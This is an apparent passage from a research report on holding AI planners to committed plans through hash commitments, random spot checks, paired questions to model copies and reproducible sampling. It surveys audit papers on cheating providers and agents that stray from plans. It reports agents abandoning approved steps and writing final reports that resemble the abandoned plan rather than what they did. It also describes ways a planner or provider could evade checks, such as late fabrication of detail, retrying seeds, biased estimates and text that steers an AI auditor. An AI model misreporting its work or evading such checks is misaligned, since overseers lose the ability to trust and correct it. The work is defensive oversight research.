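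The 2023 paper also uses copies to generate a random number fairly. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and drop any whole part. Neither copy knows the other number, so neither can steer the result. People choosing numbers for an election audit can also prevent this by exchanging salted hashes of their numbers before revealing them.

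Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied what remains possible when every answer is consistent and true. In their debate with cross-examination, one debater estimates a probability in every round. The judge has to tolerate small errors in these estimates, so the debater can bias them slightly without losing. They show that the information a debater can pass to the judge this way may grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose comparing estimates over several rounds to detect a persistent bias, which requires more work from the judge. A planner has a similar freedom if it can choose which true details of step 14 to mention.

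Because of obfuscated arguments, researchers have restricted the questions their protocols cover. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol for problems that divide into subproblems in a sufficiently stable way, which few plans are likely to do. It proves that no protocol for these problems can do better if it can only ask for human judgments and has no information about how people reach them.

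### How many paired questions does it take?

Real copies make random choices, so even an honest planner's copies sometimes disagree. A reviewer has to decide how much disagreement to accept.

Suppose the planner has two versions of step 14, a careful one and a quick one, and each copy of the planner picks either with equal probability. Two copies then disagree half the time. If the reviewer asks two copies each of five such questions, and the choices are independent, the chance of at least one disagreement is 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97%.

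Suppose the planner is honest and has settled on the careful version, but each copy has a 5% chance of giving the other version by mistake. Two copies disagree when exactly one of them makes this mistake, which happens with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. A reviewer who checks five pairs and rejects the plan at the first disagreement would therefore reject an honest planner's plan with probability 1 − 0.905^5, or 39%.

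More pairs and a more lenient rule separate the two planners much better:

| Rule | Catches the planner with two versions | Wrongly flags the honest planner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pairs, flag any disagreement | 97% | 39% |
| 5 pairs, flag 2 or more | 81% | 7% |
| 20 pairs, flag 6 or more | 98% | 1% |

The last rule needs 40 short answers, which a model produces in seconds. Requiring all provers to agree works well in Fortnow and colleagues' proof but would work badly here, because 20 copies of the honest planner would all agree only 36% of the time.

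The reviewer also has to vary the wording between copies. If the planner picks its version to suit the wording, two copies that get identical wording will always agree. The reviewer should tell one copy that lost records are a worry and the other that customers are complaining about delays, then ask both the same question about hours offline. Yes-or-no questions should differ too, because a planner that agrees with everything will give the same answer to the same question. The reviewer can ask one copy whether step 14 compares every record and the other whether it compares only a sample, so that two yeses would contradict each other.

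Short, exact answers, such as numbers, also help because they are easy to compare. Two honest copies asked to describe step 14 in prose will use different words, and someone has to decide whether the descriptions mean the same thing.

Copies that agree may still be wrong, because they come from the same model and share its mistakes and habits. They may all invent the same obvious-sounding step.

### Fixing the generator

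The paired questions would be unnecessary if a copy always produced the same text. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a random number picks one of them. The random numbers come from a program that starts from a seed, so the same seed always produces the same choices. A company can therefore commit to everything that determines the text:

1. The company sends a salted hash of the model's *weights* (the numbers that training has set), the instructions and summary plan, the settings, the software version and a seed.
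2. The reviewer replies with a random number, and the software combines it with the seed.
3. The reviewer asks for step 14.2. The software gives the model a fixed request, along with the steps above 14.2 and any earlier steps beside it. The random numbers come from the combined seed and the address 14.2.
4. An auditor who has the weights repeats the run and compares the texts.

After the second message, the text of all 1,092 steps is fixed, even though the software writes out only the few steps on the reviewer's path. Without the reviewer's random number, the company could try thousands of seeds and keep the one whose plan suited it best.

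Because the request never mentions the reviewer's worries, the planner can't fit a step to them. But this doesn't make the planner think ahead. The run that writes step 14.2 may never have access to step 15, so the two steps can contradict each other. The planner is committed to that contradiction too, and a reviewer who opens both steps will find it.

The same inputs do not always give the same text, even with random sampling turned off. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which they add numbers. Occasionally the difference changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer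 then diverges.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab asked the open model Qwen3 235B the same question 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers. The lab then rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the result, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds instead of 26. So by late 2025, someone who controlled the model, the software and the chips could reproduce the model's answers exactly if they accepted slower output.

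An outside reviewer usually controls none of these. The companies with the strongest models keep their weights secret, so either the reviewer needs an auditor both sides trust, or the company can commit to a record of the run and let the auditor check parts of it.

An auditor who cannot reproduce a run exactly can still check it approximately. The auditor feeds the company's text to the model and checks at each position whether the committed random numbers would have picked the same token. Because the model follows the company's text instead of generating the step again, a rounding difference at one position does not affect later ones. Text from the original run should match almost everywhere, while text that someone wrote to suit the reviewer should differ in many places. But the company could still make changes small enough to stay within the mismatch the auditor tolerates, and a single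 word such as "not" can reverse a step.

### Committing one level at a time

The planner can also save work by writing the tree as the reviewer moves down it. The planner commits to the three top steps, the reviewer picks one, the planner commits to the three steps inside it, and so on. For one path through six levels, the planner writes 18 steps instead of 1,092.

Some proof systems bind the prover to details it has not written out, and the prover gains almost nothing by waiting to see the challenges before it answers. In *Modern Verifiable Computation*, Thaler describes one called the GKR protocol, for calculations arranged in layers. The prover first states the final result. The verifier then sends random challenges, and the prover's replies turn the claim about each layer into a claim about the layer below. The last claim is about the input, so the verifier can check it directly.

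A small example shows how a false claim carries down to smaller claims. A table has 1 and 2 in row 0, and 8 and 10 in row 1. These numbers add up to 21, but the prover claims 22. Continuing each column in a straight line gives 15 and 18 in row 2, and 36 and 42 in row 5. The row totals also follow a straight line, 3 + 15x, where x is the row number.

The verifier asks for that line. It will immediately reject any line whose values at rows 0 and 1 don't add up to 22, so the prover sends 3 + 16x. The verifier picks row 5 at random. The prover's line gives 83 there, but the true total is 78, so the prover now has to defend a false claim about row 5. Along that row, the true entries are 36 + 6y, where y is the column number. The prover needs a line whose values at columns 0 and 1 add up to 83, so it sends 36 + 11y. The verifier picks column 3 and gets 69 from the prover's line. It works out the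 true entry, 54, and rejects the claim.

The prover knew about row 5 before it sent the second line, but that didn't help. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a false claim becomes true only if the verifier happens to pick the meeting point. If the verifier chooses among billions of numbers, that almost never happens. (The real protocol does its arithmetic within a fixed, finite set of numbers, but the reasoning is the same.)

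*Interactive oracle proofs*, which Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner introduced in 2016, combine this back-and-forth with commitments. The prover commits to a long text, the verifier sends random numbers, and the prover commits to another text that may depend on them. After several rounds, the verifier opens a few places in each text. A PCP is the special case with a single text.

Plans have the same layers, but no rule forces a bad summary to produce a bad step where the reviewer looks. If the planner has no real check in mind when it writes the summary "Check the copied records", it can still write three good steps under it once the reviewer has chosen that branch. The planner also never writes the other two top-level branches, which would hold 486 of the 729 bottom steps, so the reviewer cannot find a gap there.

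Committing a little further ahead takes back some of this freedom. Suppose the planner must always have committed to two levels below the point where the reviewer is choosing:

| What the planner commits to before each choice | Steps written for one path | Chance that the reviewer opens a given bottom step, once the planner writes it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole tree | 1,092 | 1 in 729 |
| The next two levels | 48 | 1 in 9 |
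| The next level only | 18 | 1 in 3 |

With two levels, the planner writes nine bottom steps and doesn't know which one the reviewer will open. It cannot safely leave any of the nine blank, but it can ignore the other 720.

Inspecting a second path also helps, because the new steps have to agree with everything the planner has already committed to. But by then the planner has seen what the reviewer cares about and can write the second path to match the first. The reviewer can limit this by having the planner commit at the start to shared facts, such as the total time offline. Having a fixed generator write each level also removes this freedom, because step 14.2 then has the same text whichever route the reviewer takes to it.

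## What have audits of AI systems that commit first shown?

Nobody seems to have published a test of commit-first review on AI plans. An inexpensive experiment could give one planner the same tasks under two conditions. In one, researchers would collect every step's detail before the reviewer chooses what to inspect, and in the other, the planner would write the details on request. Researchers could then compare how often reviewers find a step the planner hadn't worked out. Existing work consists of tools that lock in some other aspect of an AI agent in advance, and audits in which a company commits to records of a model's work before someone checks a random part of them.

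### Agents that fix something in advance

Many agents already write a whole plan before they act. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes this design, in which a person or a program can inspect the plan before the first step runs. Each step in its example has a task description and a tool name, about the same level of detail as the 20 summary lines of the database plan.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties a person's approval to the exact content they approved. If someone approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks that vendor, the approval no longer counts. This protects the reviewer against changes after approval, but not against late fabrication, which happens while the reviewer is still asking questions. The approved text may be detail that the planner invented in reply.

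*MemMark* (2026) uses cryptography that is closer to what committing to a plan requires. Its software hashes each decision an agent makes about its long-term memory, builds a Merkle tree over the decisions in a session and signs the root, so anyone can check a single decision without the others. But the agent has already made those decisions, and the purpose is to trace where a memory came from.

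*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) tested agents that check whether public records meet an organization's requirements, for example whether a software vulnerability report is ready for analysts to investigate. A company might accept a report that has a description and either a link to a published advisory or a severity rating with a curator-reviewed advisory. An agent that finds no curator review may accept the report anyway. In PRIME, software records a hash of the rules before the agent can run any check, so nobody can loosen them after a check fails. The software also keeps its own record of the results and rejects any conclusion they don't support.

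On 480 tasks, an agent that could read the requirements but was free to answer as it liked gave, 26.7% of the time, a conclusion that its checks did not justify. With PRIME, that never happened, because the software refused such conclusions. The hash only guarantees that the rules stayed the same. With refusals alone, one model averaged 30.1 out of 100, because a blocked agent may stop too early. When the software also pointed the agent to the remaining checks and ran any the agent skipped, the average rose to 59.2, the highest score these tasks allowed.

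PRIME commits to the standard for judging, whereas a commit-first planner would commit to the plan being judged. A plan review could use both commitments. Before opening step 14, the reviewer would write down what a sound comparison of records must include, which would make it harder for the planner to persuade them to accept less.

### Opening reasoning that the user cannot see

The closest experiment to commit-first plan review is *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which concerns how AI companies bill their customers. These companies charge for every token a model writes, including reasoning that customers never see and that is often more than ten times as long as the answer. A company could therefore report more tokens than the model wrote, or pad the reasoning with cheap filler. The paper cites a benchmark run in which OpenAI's o3 used 111 million tokens at a cost of $66,772, so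 even a small exaggeration could be expensive.

Their audit starts with a commitment:

1. The provider splits the hidden reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens.
2. It computes a *fingerprint* for each token from two *embeddings*, one of the token and one of its block. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so similar texts get similar numbers. The auditor decides which program computes them.
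3. The provider hashes the fingerprints, builds a Merkle tree over them and commits to the root.
4. A customer who doubts the bill picks blocks at random, by default 30% of them, and a random 10% of the tokens in each.
5. The provider sends those fingerprints with their sibling hashes, and the auditor checks them against the root.

The published hash check has two of the gaps that a plan's Merkle tree must avoid. The provider chooses whether each sibling goes on the left or the right, so nothing ties an opened token to the position the customer picked. The procedure also repeats the last leaf until the number of leaves is a power of two, so a trace of 5,000 tokens has the same root as a trace of 8,192 tokens with the same 5,000 fingerprints followed by 3,192 copies of the last one.

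Even with both gaps closed, the hash check can't detect filler. If the model wrote 2,000 tokens and the provider adds 6,000 more, the provider can hash all 8,000, and every one will match the root, just as a planner's blank steps do.

Sun and colleagues therefore added a check of meaning. They trained two small neural networks, which see only the embeddings. One scores how well the sampled tokens fit their block, and the other scores how well the block fits the visible answer. Random words fail the first test, and coherent reasoning copied from a different question should fail the second. If the scores are too low, the customer opens more blocks, one at a time, until the audit passes or no blocks are left. A provider that never passes may have to show the original reasoning.

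They tested this on reasoning that the model DeepSeek-R1 had written about medicine, code, mathematics and general questions. A second set of mathematics problems, which they had left out of the training, showed whether the networks could handle unfamiliar material. They held back 1,000 examples from each of the five sets for testing, and padded them with five kinds of filler. The table shows how often each network, used alone, flagged the text:

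| What the provider added | Flagged by the token-and-block network | Flagged by the block-and-answer network |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 91.2% | 99.7% |
| Words close in meaning to the question, reasoning or answer | 95.6% | 97.5% |
| Words copied from the question, reasoning or answer | 74.7% | 93.3% |
| Reasoning from other questions | not tested | 86.5% |
| Retrieved passages on a similar subject | not tested | 97.0% |
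| Nothing (honest reasoning) | 17.1% | 12.1% |

The full audit caught 94.7% of padded traces on average when the provider added three filler tokens for every real one, which makes the reasoning four times as expensive. For copied words the rate was 84.3%. When the provider forged only 10% of the tokens, the audit caught it 40.1% of the time. Sun and colleagues argue that a provider has less to gain from a small fraud. That is a fair answer about billing, but if a planner fills one step in ten with empty text, that step may be the one that protects the customer records.

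The last row matters just as much, because it shows that each network flagged more than a tenth of honest reasoning. This happened partly because real reasoning includes digressions. Sun and colleagues gave a language model the full text of the blocks that the second network had misjudged. For 36.7% of the honest ones, it agreed with the network that the block did not support the answer. Plans also contain honest steps that look unrelated to the task. For example, copying customer records may fail unless an expired security certificate is renewed first.

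The audit also reveals some of what it is meant to protect. With 256-token blocks, an audit of honest reasoning opened 38% of the blocks on average, and a language model could reconstruct the gist of a block from the opened material, though not its wording. The owner of a confidential plan would have to expect similar leakage if reviewers checked embeddings instead of text.

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later showed that text the model never produced while reasoning can pass the meaning check, because the commitment binds a provider to a trace without showing where the trace came from. A planner's root has the same limit. If a reviewer finds that step 14 fits its summary, they learn only that the planner can write a step that fits.

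### Checking which model ran

A provider can also cheat by running a smaller model than the one the customer pays for, or by running the right model at lower numerical precision. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) designed an audit for this. The auditor doesn't have to judge what the output means, because the advertised model determines what the output should have been.

The provider first publishes a hash of the full-precision model. For each request, the server records the scores used to pick each token and returns a commitment to that record with the answer. Even for the largest open models, the record takes only about 1 KB per token, because the server can keep just the highest scores. The server can delete the record if nobody asks for an audit within a set time.

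The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and identifies itself only after the answer and the commitment have arrived. The server must then run the request again on the full-precision model, using the same tokens, and prove how far the recorded scores are from the recomputed ones. Rounding causes small differences even on honest servers. In tests with LLaMA3-70B, the difference exceeded a fixed threshold at 0.017% of tokens on an honest server, 1.7% on one with coarser arithmetic, and 11% on one that substituted a model about a ninth of the size.

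Guo and colleagues tested four open models on 1,500 questions, some of which they used only to set the thresholds. A single audit caught a substituted model between 42% and 99% of the time, depending on the model and the type of question, but caught coarser arithmetic only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time. Even these low rates are enough if the auditor runs many audits. If a server cheats on a tenth of its requests and an audit detects a bad one 1% of the time, each audit has a 0.1% chance of catching the server. The usual spot-checking formula then gives a 95% chance of catching it after about 3,000 audits.

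An honest server must also pass that many audits. Guo and colleagues suggest allowing up to three flagged requests among 3,000 a day. With at most one false alarm in 100,000 requests, an honest server would then fail on fewer than one day in ten million. The cheating server would fail on at least 30% of days, so its chance of passing every day for a month is at most about 1 in 40,000. The researchers had to extrapolate the false-alarm rate using a statistical model of rare events, because they tested only a few thousand honest requests and all of them passed.

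Recording and committing slowed the servers by at most 1%. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request on a graphics card. The test system produced the proofs inside a protected part of a processor rather than with cryptography alone. The extra time is bearable because an auditor needs proofs for fewer than one request in 100,000. The researchers did not test inflated token counts, but they argue with a proof that inflation is a special case of substituting a model.

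The server commits to every record before it learns which request is an audit, and that order also suits plan review. But Guo and colleagues assume a provider that cheats on at least 10% of requests, because occasional cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. A single bad step in a plan leaves no pattern to find. A company that reviews many plans could still catch a planner's habits by checking random steps. If the planner leaves one step in 200 blank in every plan, opening one random step per plan gives a 95% chance of finding a blank after about 600 plans. By then the company will have approved hundreds of plans with blank steps.

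### Checking only some of the layers

A language model passes its input through a series of *layers*, each of which transforms the output of the one before. In *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), the provider proves separately that it computed each layer correctly, without revealing the model's weights. Commitments to the values passed between layers link the proofs. An auditor who verifies every proof has a negligible chance of accepting a false computation, but an auditor short of time can verify a sample.

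If the auditor verifies s of L layers at random, Wang gives the chance of catching a provider that tampered with one layer as at least

s / L

and the chance over r independent audits as at least

1 − (1 − s/L)^r

A single audit of 3 of the 12 layers catches the provider 25% of the time, and ten audits catch it 94% of the time. The formula slightly overestimates these rates because Wang's proofs also cover the first step, which turns words into numbers, and the last, which turns numbers back into words, so a 12-layer model has 14 pieces. An audit of three random pieces includes a particular one 21% of the time, and ten audits include it at least once 91% of the time.

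These figures hold only if the provider commits to the values between all the layers before the auditor chooses which layers to check. Wang warns that a provider who learns the choice earlier can tamper with the other layers undetected, and recommends computing the choice from the published commitments (the Fiat–Shamir method). But unless the auditor adds a random number after the commitments are published, the provider can retry until the sample misses the layer it tampered with. Even if the auditor verified 13 of the 14 pieces, the provider would need about 14 tries on average.

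Wang also proposes verifying the most influential layers first, using a score for how strongly each layer affects the output. In GPT-2, the top half of the layers accounted for 64.7% of the total influence, compared with 54.3% for a random half. Like always opening the steps that look dangerous, this method is weaker if the provider can predict what the auditor will check. Wang allows it only if the provider doesn't know how the auditor chooses, but the provider has the model and could estimate the same ranking.

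All of this is analysis, and none of it was tested against a cheating provider. The measurements cover small pieces of models. Proving one complete layer with a width of 128 numbers per token took 94 seconds on an ordinary processor, while GPT-2, a model from 2019, has a width of 768.

*PoGO* (Orlicki, 2025) applies the same order of events to model training. A participant publishes a compressed copy of the new weights, along with the Merkle root of the full-precision weights. A random number unknown at that time then picks one 10-megabyte chunk of the full weights, which others compare with the compressed copy. GPT-3's weights would fill about 70,000 such chunks, and somebody who forged 1% of them would pass a single check 99% of the time. Orlicki acknowledges that one chunk is unlikely to expose a sophisticated forgery and suggests opening several. The paper offers a design and cost estimates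 but no experiment, so it is weak evidence that the checks would work in practice.

### Having a language model read the committed files

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) uses a language model to judge the meaning of files in a private codebase. The model works as an AI agent on protected hardware, so both the codebase's owner and an outside questioner can trust it. The owner first hashes every file and gives the agent the full list of hashes. The outsider then sends yes-or-no questions, and the agent opens whatever files it needs. If a file doesn't match its hash, the audit stops. The outsider can ask at most about 40 questions and sees only "true," "false," "unsure" or "error," so very little of the code can leak. A company could use a similar arrangement for plan steps that contain passwords.

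Rowstron tested a prototype on the public code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The prototype simulated the protected hardware, and its agent used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. For each paper, the system answered whether the code implemented what the paper described and whether there was good evidence that the paper's results came from the code. It answered yes in 37 of 42 cases, and Rowstron judged the other five answers to be correct observations about the code. When he paired each codebase with a randomly chosen wrong paper, all 42 answers were no.

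Three further questions covered whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was fit for production, and whether its cryptography was correct. These answers were less consistent, and 18 of 63 changed in the run with the wrong papers even though the code was the same. A coding tool with full access to the files disagreed with 11 of the 63, but agreed with every answer to the two earlier questions.

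According to the coding tool, the source files in the StreamBox codebase were empty shells, although every file matched its hash. The agent correctly answered that the code did not implement the paper, but it also answered that the code seemed complete and tested. An AI reviewer could likewise judge a committed plan step to be complete when it has the right structure but no content.

Fixing the files first also stops the owner from adjusting them to suit the questions. But before fixing them, the owner can still add text that tells the auditor what to conclude. Rowstron's defense is that the signed record of the audit would preserve the evidence. An AI reviewer that reads plan steps also needs some protection against such text, since a planner could write a step to persuade it.

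### What the checks establish about a plan step

These audits answer different questions, and only two of them include a check of meaning added on top of the hashes:

| Audit | What is fixed first | What a passed check establishes | What judges the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Fingerprints of the hidden reasoning | The opened tokens belong to the committed text and seem related to the answer | Two small neural networks |
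| Guo and colleagues | The model and the scores behind each token | The answers come from the advertised model, apart from rounding | Nothing |
| Wang | The model and the values between its layers | The verified layers ran correctly | Nothing |
| Orlicki | The weights after training | The opened chunk agrees with the compressed copy | Nothing |
| Rowstron | Every file in a codebase | The auditor read the files that the owner committed to | A language model |

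The audits by Guo and colleagues and by Wang don't require judging what a text means, because the audited model determines the correct result of every calculation and an auditor can find that result by repeating the calculation. If a planner used such a system, a reviewer could confirm that the advertised model, rather than a cheaper one, wrote step 14 of a plan, but the step could still be unsound.

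Hashes were no longer enough when the committed item was text whose value depended on its meaning. *TRACE* (2026) illustrates this for plans with an invented flood rescue, which is a worked scenario rather than a measured result. A program checks a proposal to send a boat north and finds nothing wrong, because the boat exists, it has enough room and the deadline is clear. A second check examines the reasons behind the proposal. The predicted chance of success is high, but the model has too little support for that prediction in an unfamiliar situation. The system puts the trip on hold and requests another review of the route.

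Rowstron's results suggest that an AI reader can already help a plan reviewer check whether the detail of step 14 does what its summary promises. This check compares two committed texts, like the questions about papers and code that the agent answered reliably. An AI reader may be less reliable at judging whether steps 14.1 to 14.3 would catch a lost record, which is closer to the questions about quality, where the agent's answers varied between runs even though the text was fixed.

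## What if later steps depend on things not yet known?

Suppose step 3 of the database migration scans the old database for damaged records and step 9 repairs them. Nobody knows yet whether the scan will find 40 damaged records or 400,000, and the two cases need very different repairs. If the planner has to write out step 9 before any work starts, it has to guess. It might write "Correct the 40 damaged records by hand," and that text would match the root even if the guess was wrong.

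Requiring a planner to commit to every detail up front is meant to prevent invented detail, but it can also cause it. If the planner makes up step 9 before the reviewer asks about it, it can't fit the text to the question, but the step is no better planned than if it were blank. The rule also puts planners at a disadvantage when they admit what they don't know. Suppose 30 of 200 steps depend on later findings, and the planner leaves them blank. A reviewer who opens 22 steps at random and rejects the plan if any are blank will reject it about 98% of the time. A planner that fills all 30 with plausible guesses may well pass.

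How much an agent loses by planning everything first depends on how much it learns during the work. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) contrasts agents that plan the whole task from the request alone with agents that choose each action after seeing the results of earlier ones. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tested both kinds with three models on four sets of tasks. Agents that revised their plans did better in seven of the 12 combinations, and those with fixed plans did better in the other five. Revising helped all three models in ALFWorld, a game of household chores where an agent often has to search for an object before it can use it. One model succeeded on 66% of tasks there with revision and 55% without. On software repairs, two of the three models did better with a fixed plan.

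Some unknowns are also easy to remove. A planner with read-only access to the database can run the scan while planning, then commit to a step 9 that fits the result. The difficulty remains for facts that can be learned only by doing the work, such as how the new database behaves under real traffic.

### Four ways to commit to an unknown step

The planner can handle step 9 in four ways without guessing:

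| What the planner commits to | What the plan contains for step 9 | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A rule for deciding | "If the scan finds fewer than 500 damaged records, an engineer corrects them by hand. Otherwise, stop." | Cases the rule doesn't cover |
| Every branch | A full set of smaller steps for each possible result | Results nobody listed |
| A marked gap | "Not yet known. The planner fills this in after step 3 and before step 4. The repair may not delete records." | The repair, within those limits |
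| Stages | Nothing, because the first stage ends at step 3 | Everything after step 3 |

A *rule* takes the least work to write. Researchers write similar rules when they register a plan for analyzing data they haven't collected yet. *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (2022) describes such a plan as a mapping, fixed in advance, from the data to the decisions the researcher will make. A reviewer can test the rule for step 9 before the work starts by trying it on 0, 499, 500 and 400,000 damaged records. To bind the planner, the rule should include the program that counts the damaged records. Otherwise the planner could decide during the scan what "damaged" means, and so choose whether the count is 499 or 500. The rule also needs a default, such as stopping to ask an engineer, for results that nobody foresaw.

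Listing *every branch* settles the most in advance, but the number of plans grows quickly. With three options at each of six decision points, there are 3^6, or 729, possible plans, and ten decision points give 59,049. If the options at each point are the same whatever happened earlier, the planner needs to write only 18 pieces, but they still have to fit together in all 729 combinations. Economists who register their analyses in advance face the same problem, because the question behind one table often depends on the results in the previous one.

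The company will carry out only one of the 729 plans, and a reviewer who reads 22 of them at random has a 3% chance of reading that one. It is better for the reviewer to wait until the work reaches a decision point, see which branch applies, and then draw a random sample from that branch before anyone carries it out. This is possible because the planner has already committed to all the branches.

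When an honest planner doesn't yet know a fact that a later step needs, it can leave a *marked gap* in the plan. The gap should name the earlier step that will supply the fact, the point by which the planner must fill it, and limits on what may go there. A calendar date is a weak deadline because work may reach the step with the gap before then, so the software should refuse to start that step until the planner has filled the gap. The planner also has to commit to the new text before the reviewer decides whether to inspect it. Otherwise, it could make up the details after learning that they will be inspected.

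A lazy planner could mark 120 of its 200 steps "not yet known." The reviewer should therefore see the number of these gaps at the start and inspect some at random. If the planner could have looked up the missing fact while planning, the gap counts as a bad step.

With *stages*, the planner commits to one part of the work in full, the reviewer inspects it, and the agent carries it out. The planner then writes the next part knowing the results. It also learns what the reviewer cares about, as it does when it commits to a plan tree one level at a time. However, stages take more of the reviewer's time. If a tenth of the steps are bad, the reviewer must open 21 steps in a single review of 200 to have a 90% chance of finding a bad one. With four stages of 50 steps, the reviewer must open 18 steps per stage, or 72 in all, to have the same chance in every stage.

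By the last stage, it may also be too late for a reviewer to say no. If the agent deleted the old tables in stage 2, the reviewer of stage 3 can't send the company back to them. The company should therefore still be able to return to the old system at the end of each stage, and any step it can't undo should come after a review of everything that depends on that step.

### Changing a plan after committing to it

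Even a plan with good rules and marked gaps will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the scan in step 3 shows that the old database stores dates in two formats, which would make the comparison in step 14.2 report thousands of false differences. The planner should be able to add a step that converts the dates.

Once it can fill in the later steps, the AI commits to a complete new version of the plan. The new commitment includes the previous root, so the versions form a chain, and the old version stays on record, as withdrawn entries do in Anthropic's ledger. Partial updates are not enough. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, tried to compare published psychology studies with their registered plans. They couldn't reconstruct the final plan for two studies, because the researchers had left several versions and partial updates without a clear order.

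Steps that haven't changed should keep their old salts so that their leaf hashes stay the same. The reviewer's software can then compare the two lists of leaves and show which steps are different. The reviewer opens all of those and also draws a fresh random sample from the whole plan. The reviewer shouldn't reuse the old sample, because the planner now knows which 178 of the 200 steps the reviewer didn't open. The fresh sample has to include unchanged steps, since a change to step 14 can make step 15 wrong.

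A planner could also use an amendment to escape an inspection. If the reviewer's random draw picks step 14 and step 14 is blank, the planner might invent a reason to rewrite it. The software can block this by refusing amendments between the draw and the opening. It records the request, but the planner still has to open the version it committed to. If that version is bad, the failure stays on the record of every later version, so the planner can't erase it by amending the plan and trying again.

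For amendments at other times, the most useful evidence is the old version of the changed step, which the reviewer can demand to see because the planner is still bound to it. In the honest case, the old step 14.2 is a complete comparison that would have worked with one date format, the log of step 3 shows two formats, and the changes affect only steps that use dates. The reviewer has reason to doubt the explanation if the old step is blank, if the planner could have known the "new" fact all along, or if the amendment also shortens an unrelated backup.

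Reviewers can see patterns across many plans that they would miss in a single case. When a reviewer draws 22 of 200 steps, amendment requests unrelated to the inspection should fall on a drawn step about 11% of the time. If a planner makes 20 requests while drawn steps are waiting to be opened, the probability that at least 10 of them concern those steps by chance is about 1 in 60,000.

Scientists also distinguish changing a plan from hiding the change. *When and how to deviate from a preregistration* (2024) lists unforeseen events, mistakes in the plan, missing information and false assumptions as reasons to depart from a preregistered plan, and evaluates each departure by how it affects the rigor and validity of the test. A study protocol, *From Assistance to Autonomy*, describes a planned table of departures that will give the original decision, the change, the reason, and the result of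 the originally planned analysis. The last column would be useful for AI plans too, because the planner would have to state what the old step would have done given the new fact.

### Holding the agent to the approved steps

A commitment fixes the text of a plan, but not what the agent does afterward. An agent could reveal 22 excellent steps, get approval and then do something else.

Users do complain when agents depart from plans. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 reports of an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't expect. In 763 of these reports (11.5%), the agent had departed from the course the user expected, such as a plan the user had approved. The 11.5% is a share of complaints and doesn't measure how often agents depart from plans.

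Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, come closer to a rate with a study of 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. In the 2,646 sessions where the agent had stated a plan, it abandoned 27.7% of the planned steps on average. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because a language model extracted the steps from the agents' messages, and about a fifth of the steps in a hand-checked sample weren't in the text. Most of these plans were passing remarks about what the agent would do next, and nobody had approved them.

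The departures seem to have done little harm, since developers were no more likely to correct the agent's code later when it had strayed far from its plan. But while the agent's final report tended to match what it had done when it followed its plan, the report tended to look more like the abandoned plan when it strayed. A reviewer who wants to know whether the agent carried out the approved steps should therefore read the log of its actions, which the agent doesn't write.

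In controlled tests, agents strayed from their plans more often. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* had agents write a plan and then gave it to the same model as background while it worked. On household chores, software repairs and one of the two sets of web tasks, 12% to 45% of runs carried out all the planned steps in order, depending on the model and the task. On the other set of web tasks, 42% to 68% did. In the household game, 37% to 50% of runs kept to plans of four or five steps, 5% to 21% kept to plans of six or seven, and almost none kept to longer ones. A program judged whether runs followed their plans. It agreed only modestly with two human judges, who agreed with each other no better, so whether an agent followed a step written in ordinary language is partly a matter of opinion.

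Agents rarely contradict themselves over a single decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' stated decisions with their next actions and found mismatches in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases when the agent had to mark its decision explicitly. When a program had to infer the decision from free text, the apparent mismatch rates for two of the models were 22% and 26%. Some of the reported departures probably come from loose measurement, but the sharp fall with plan length suggests that many are real.

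Asking the agent to promise to follow the rules doesn't help. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models said in every run that they were strongly committed to the rules, then broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the assurance was the same every time, it couldn't be used to predict which runs would fail.

Reminders and enforcement work better. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 21,120 runs of a coding agent told to find a bug, reproduce it with a test, fix it and check the fix. Depending on the model, the agent skipped phases, changed their order or added its own. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the number of bugs fixed. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, a program handed the agent its planned subgoals one by one. With one model, this raised success on household chores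 from 48% to 84%.

A system for carrying out approved plans can use the same design. The software gives the agent one committed step at a time, the agent labels every action with the step it belongs to, and any action without a matching step waits for a person. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) offers a strict standard for checking the log. An omitted step counts as a failure even if the final result is good, and if the agent revised its plan, the judge also checks whether it followed the revision.

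Holding an agent strictly to a bad plan can do harm. In Liu and colleagues' tests, plans with an important phase missing could do more damage than having no plan. Agents also fixed some bugs only when they had no plan. With the standard plan, which told them to write a test that reproduced the bug, they had written a wrong test and then kept changing the code to satisfy it. Making a planner guess step 9 and an agent carry out the guess could do similar damage. *CivBench* (2026), which tested agents on the strategy game Civilization VI, found that they often failed to do what they had said they would within ten turns, but it notes that its score doesn't show whether the stated action was still a good idea.

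### What happened when scientists had to fix their plans first

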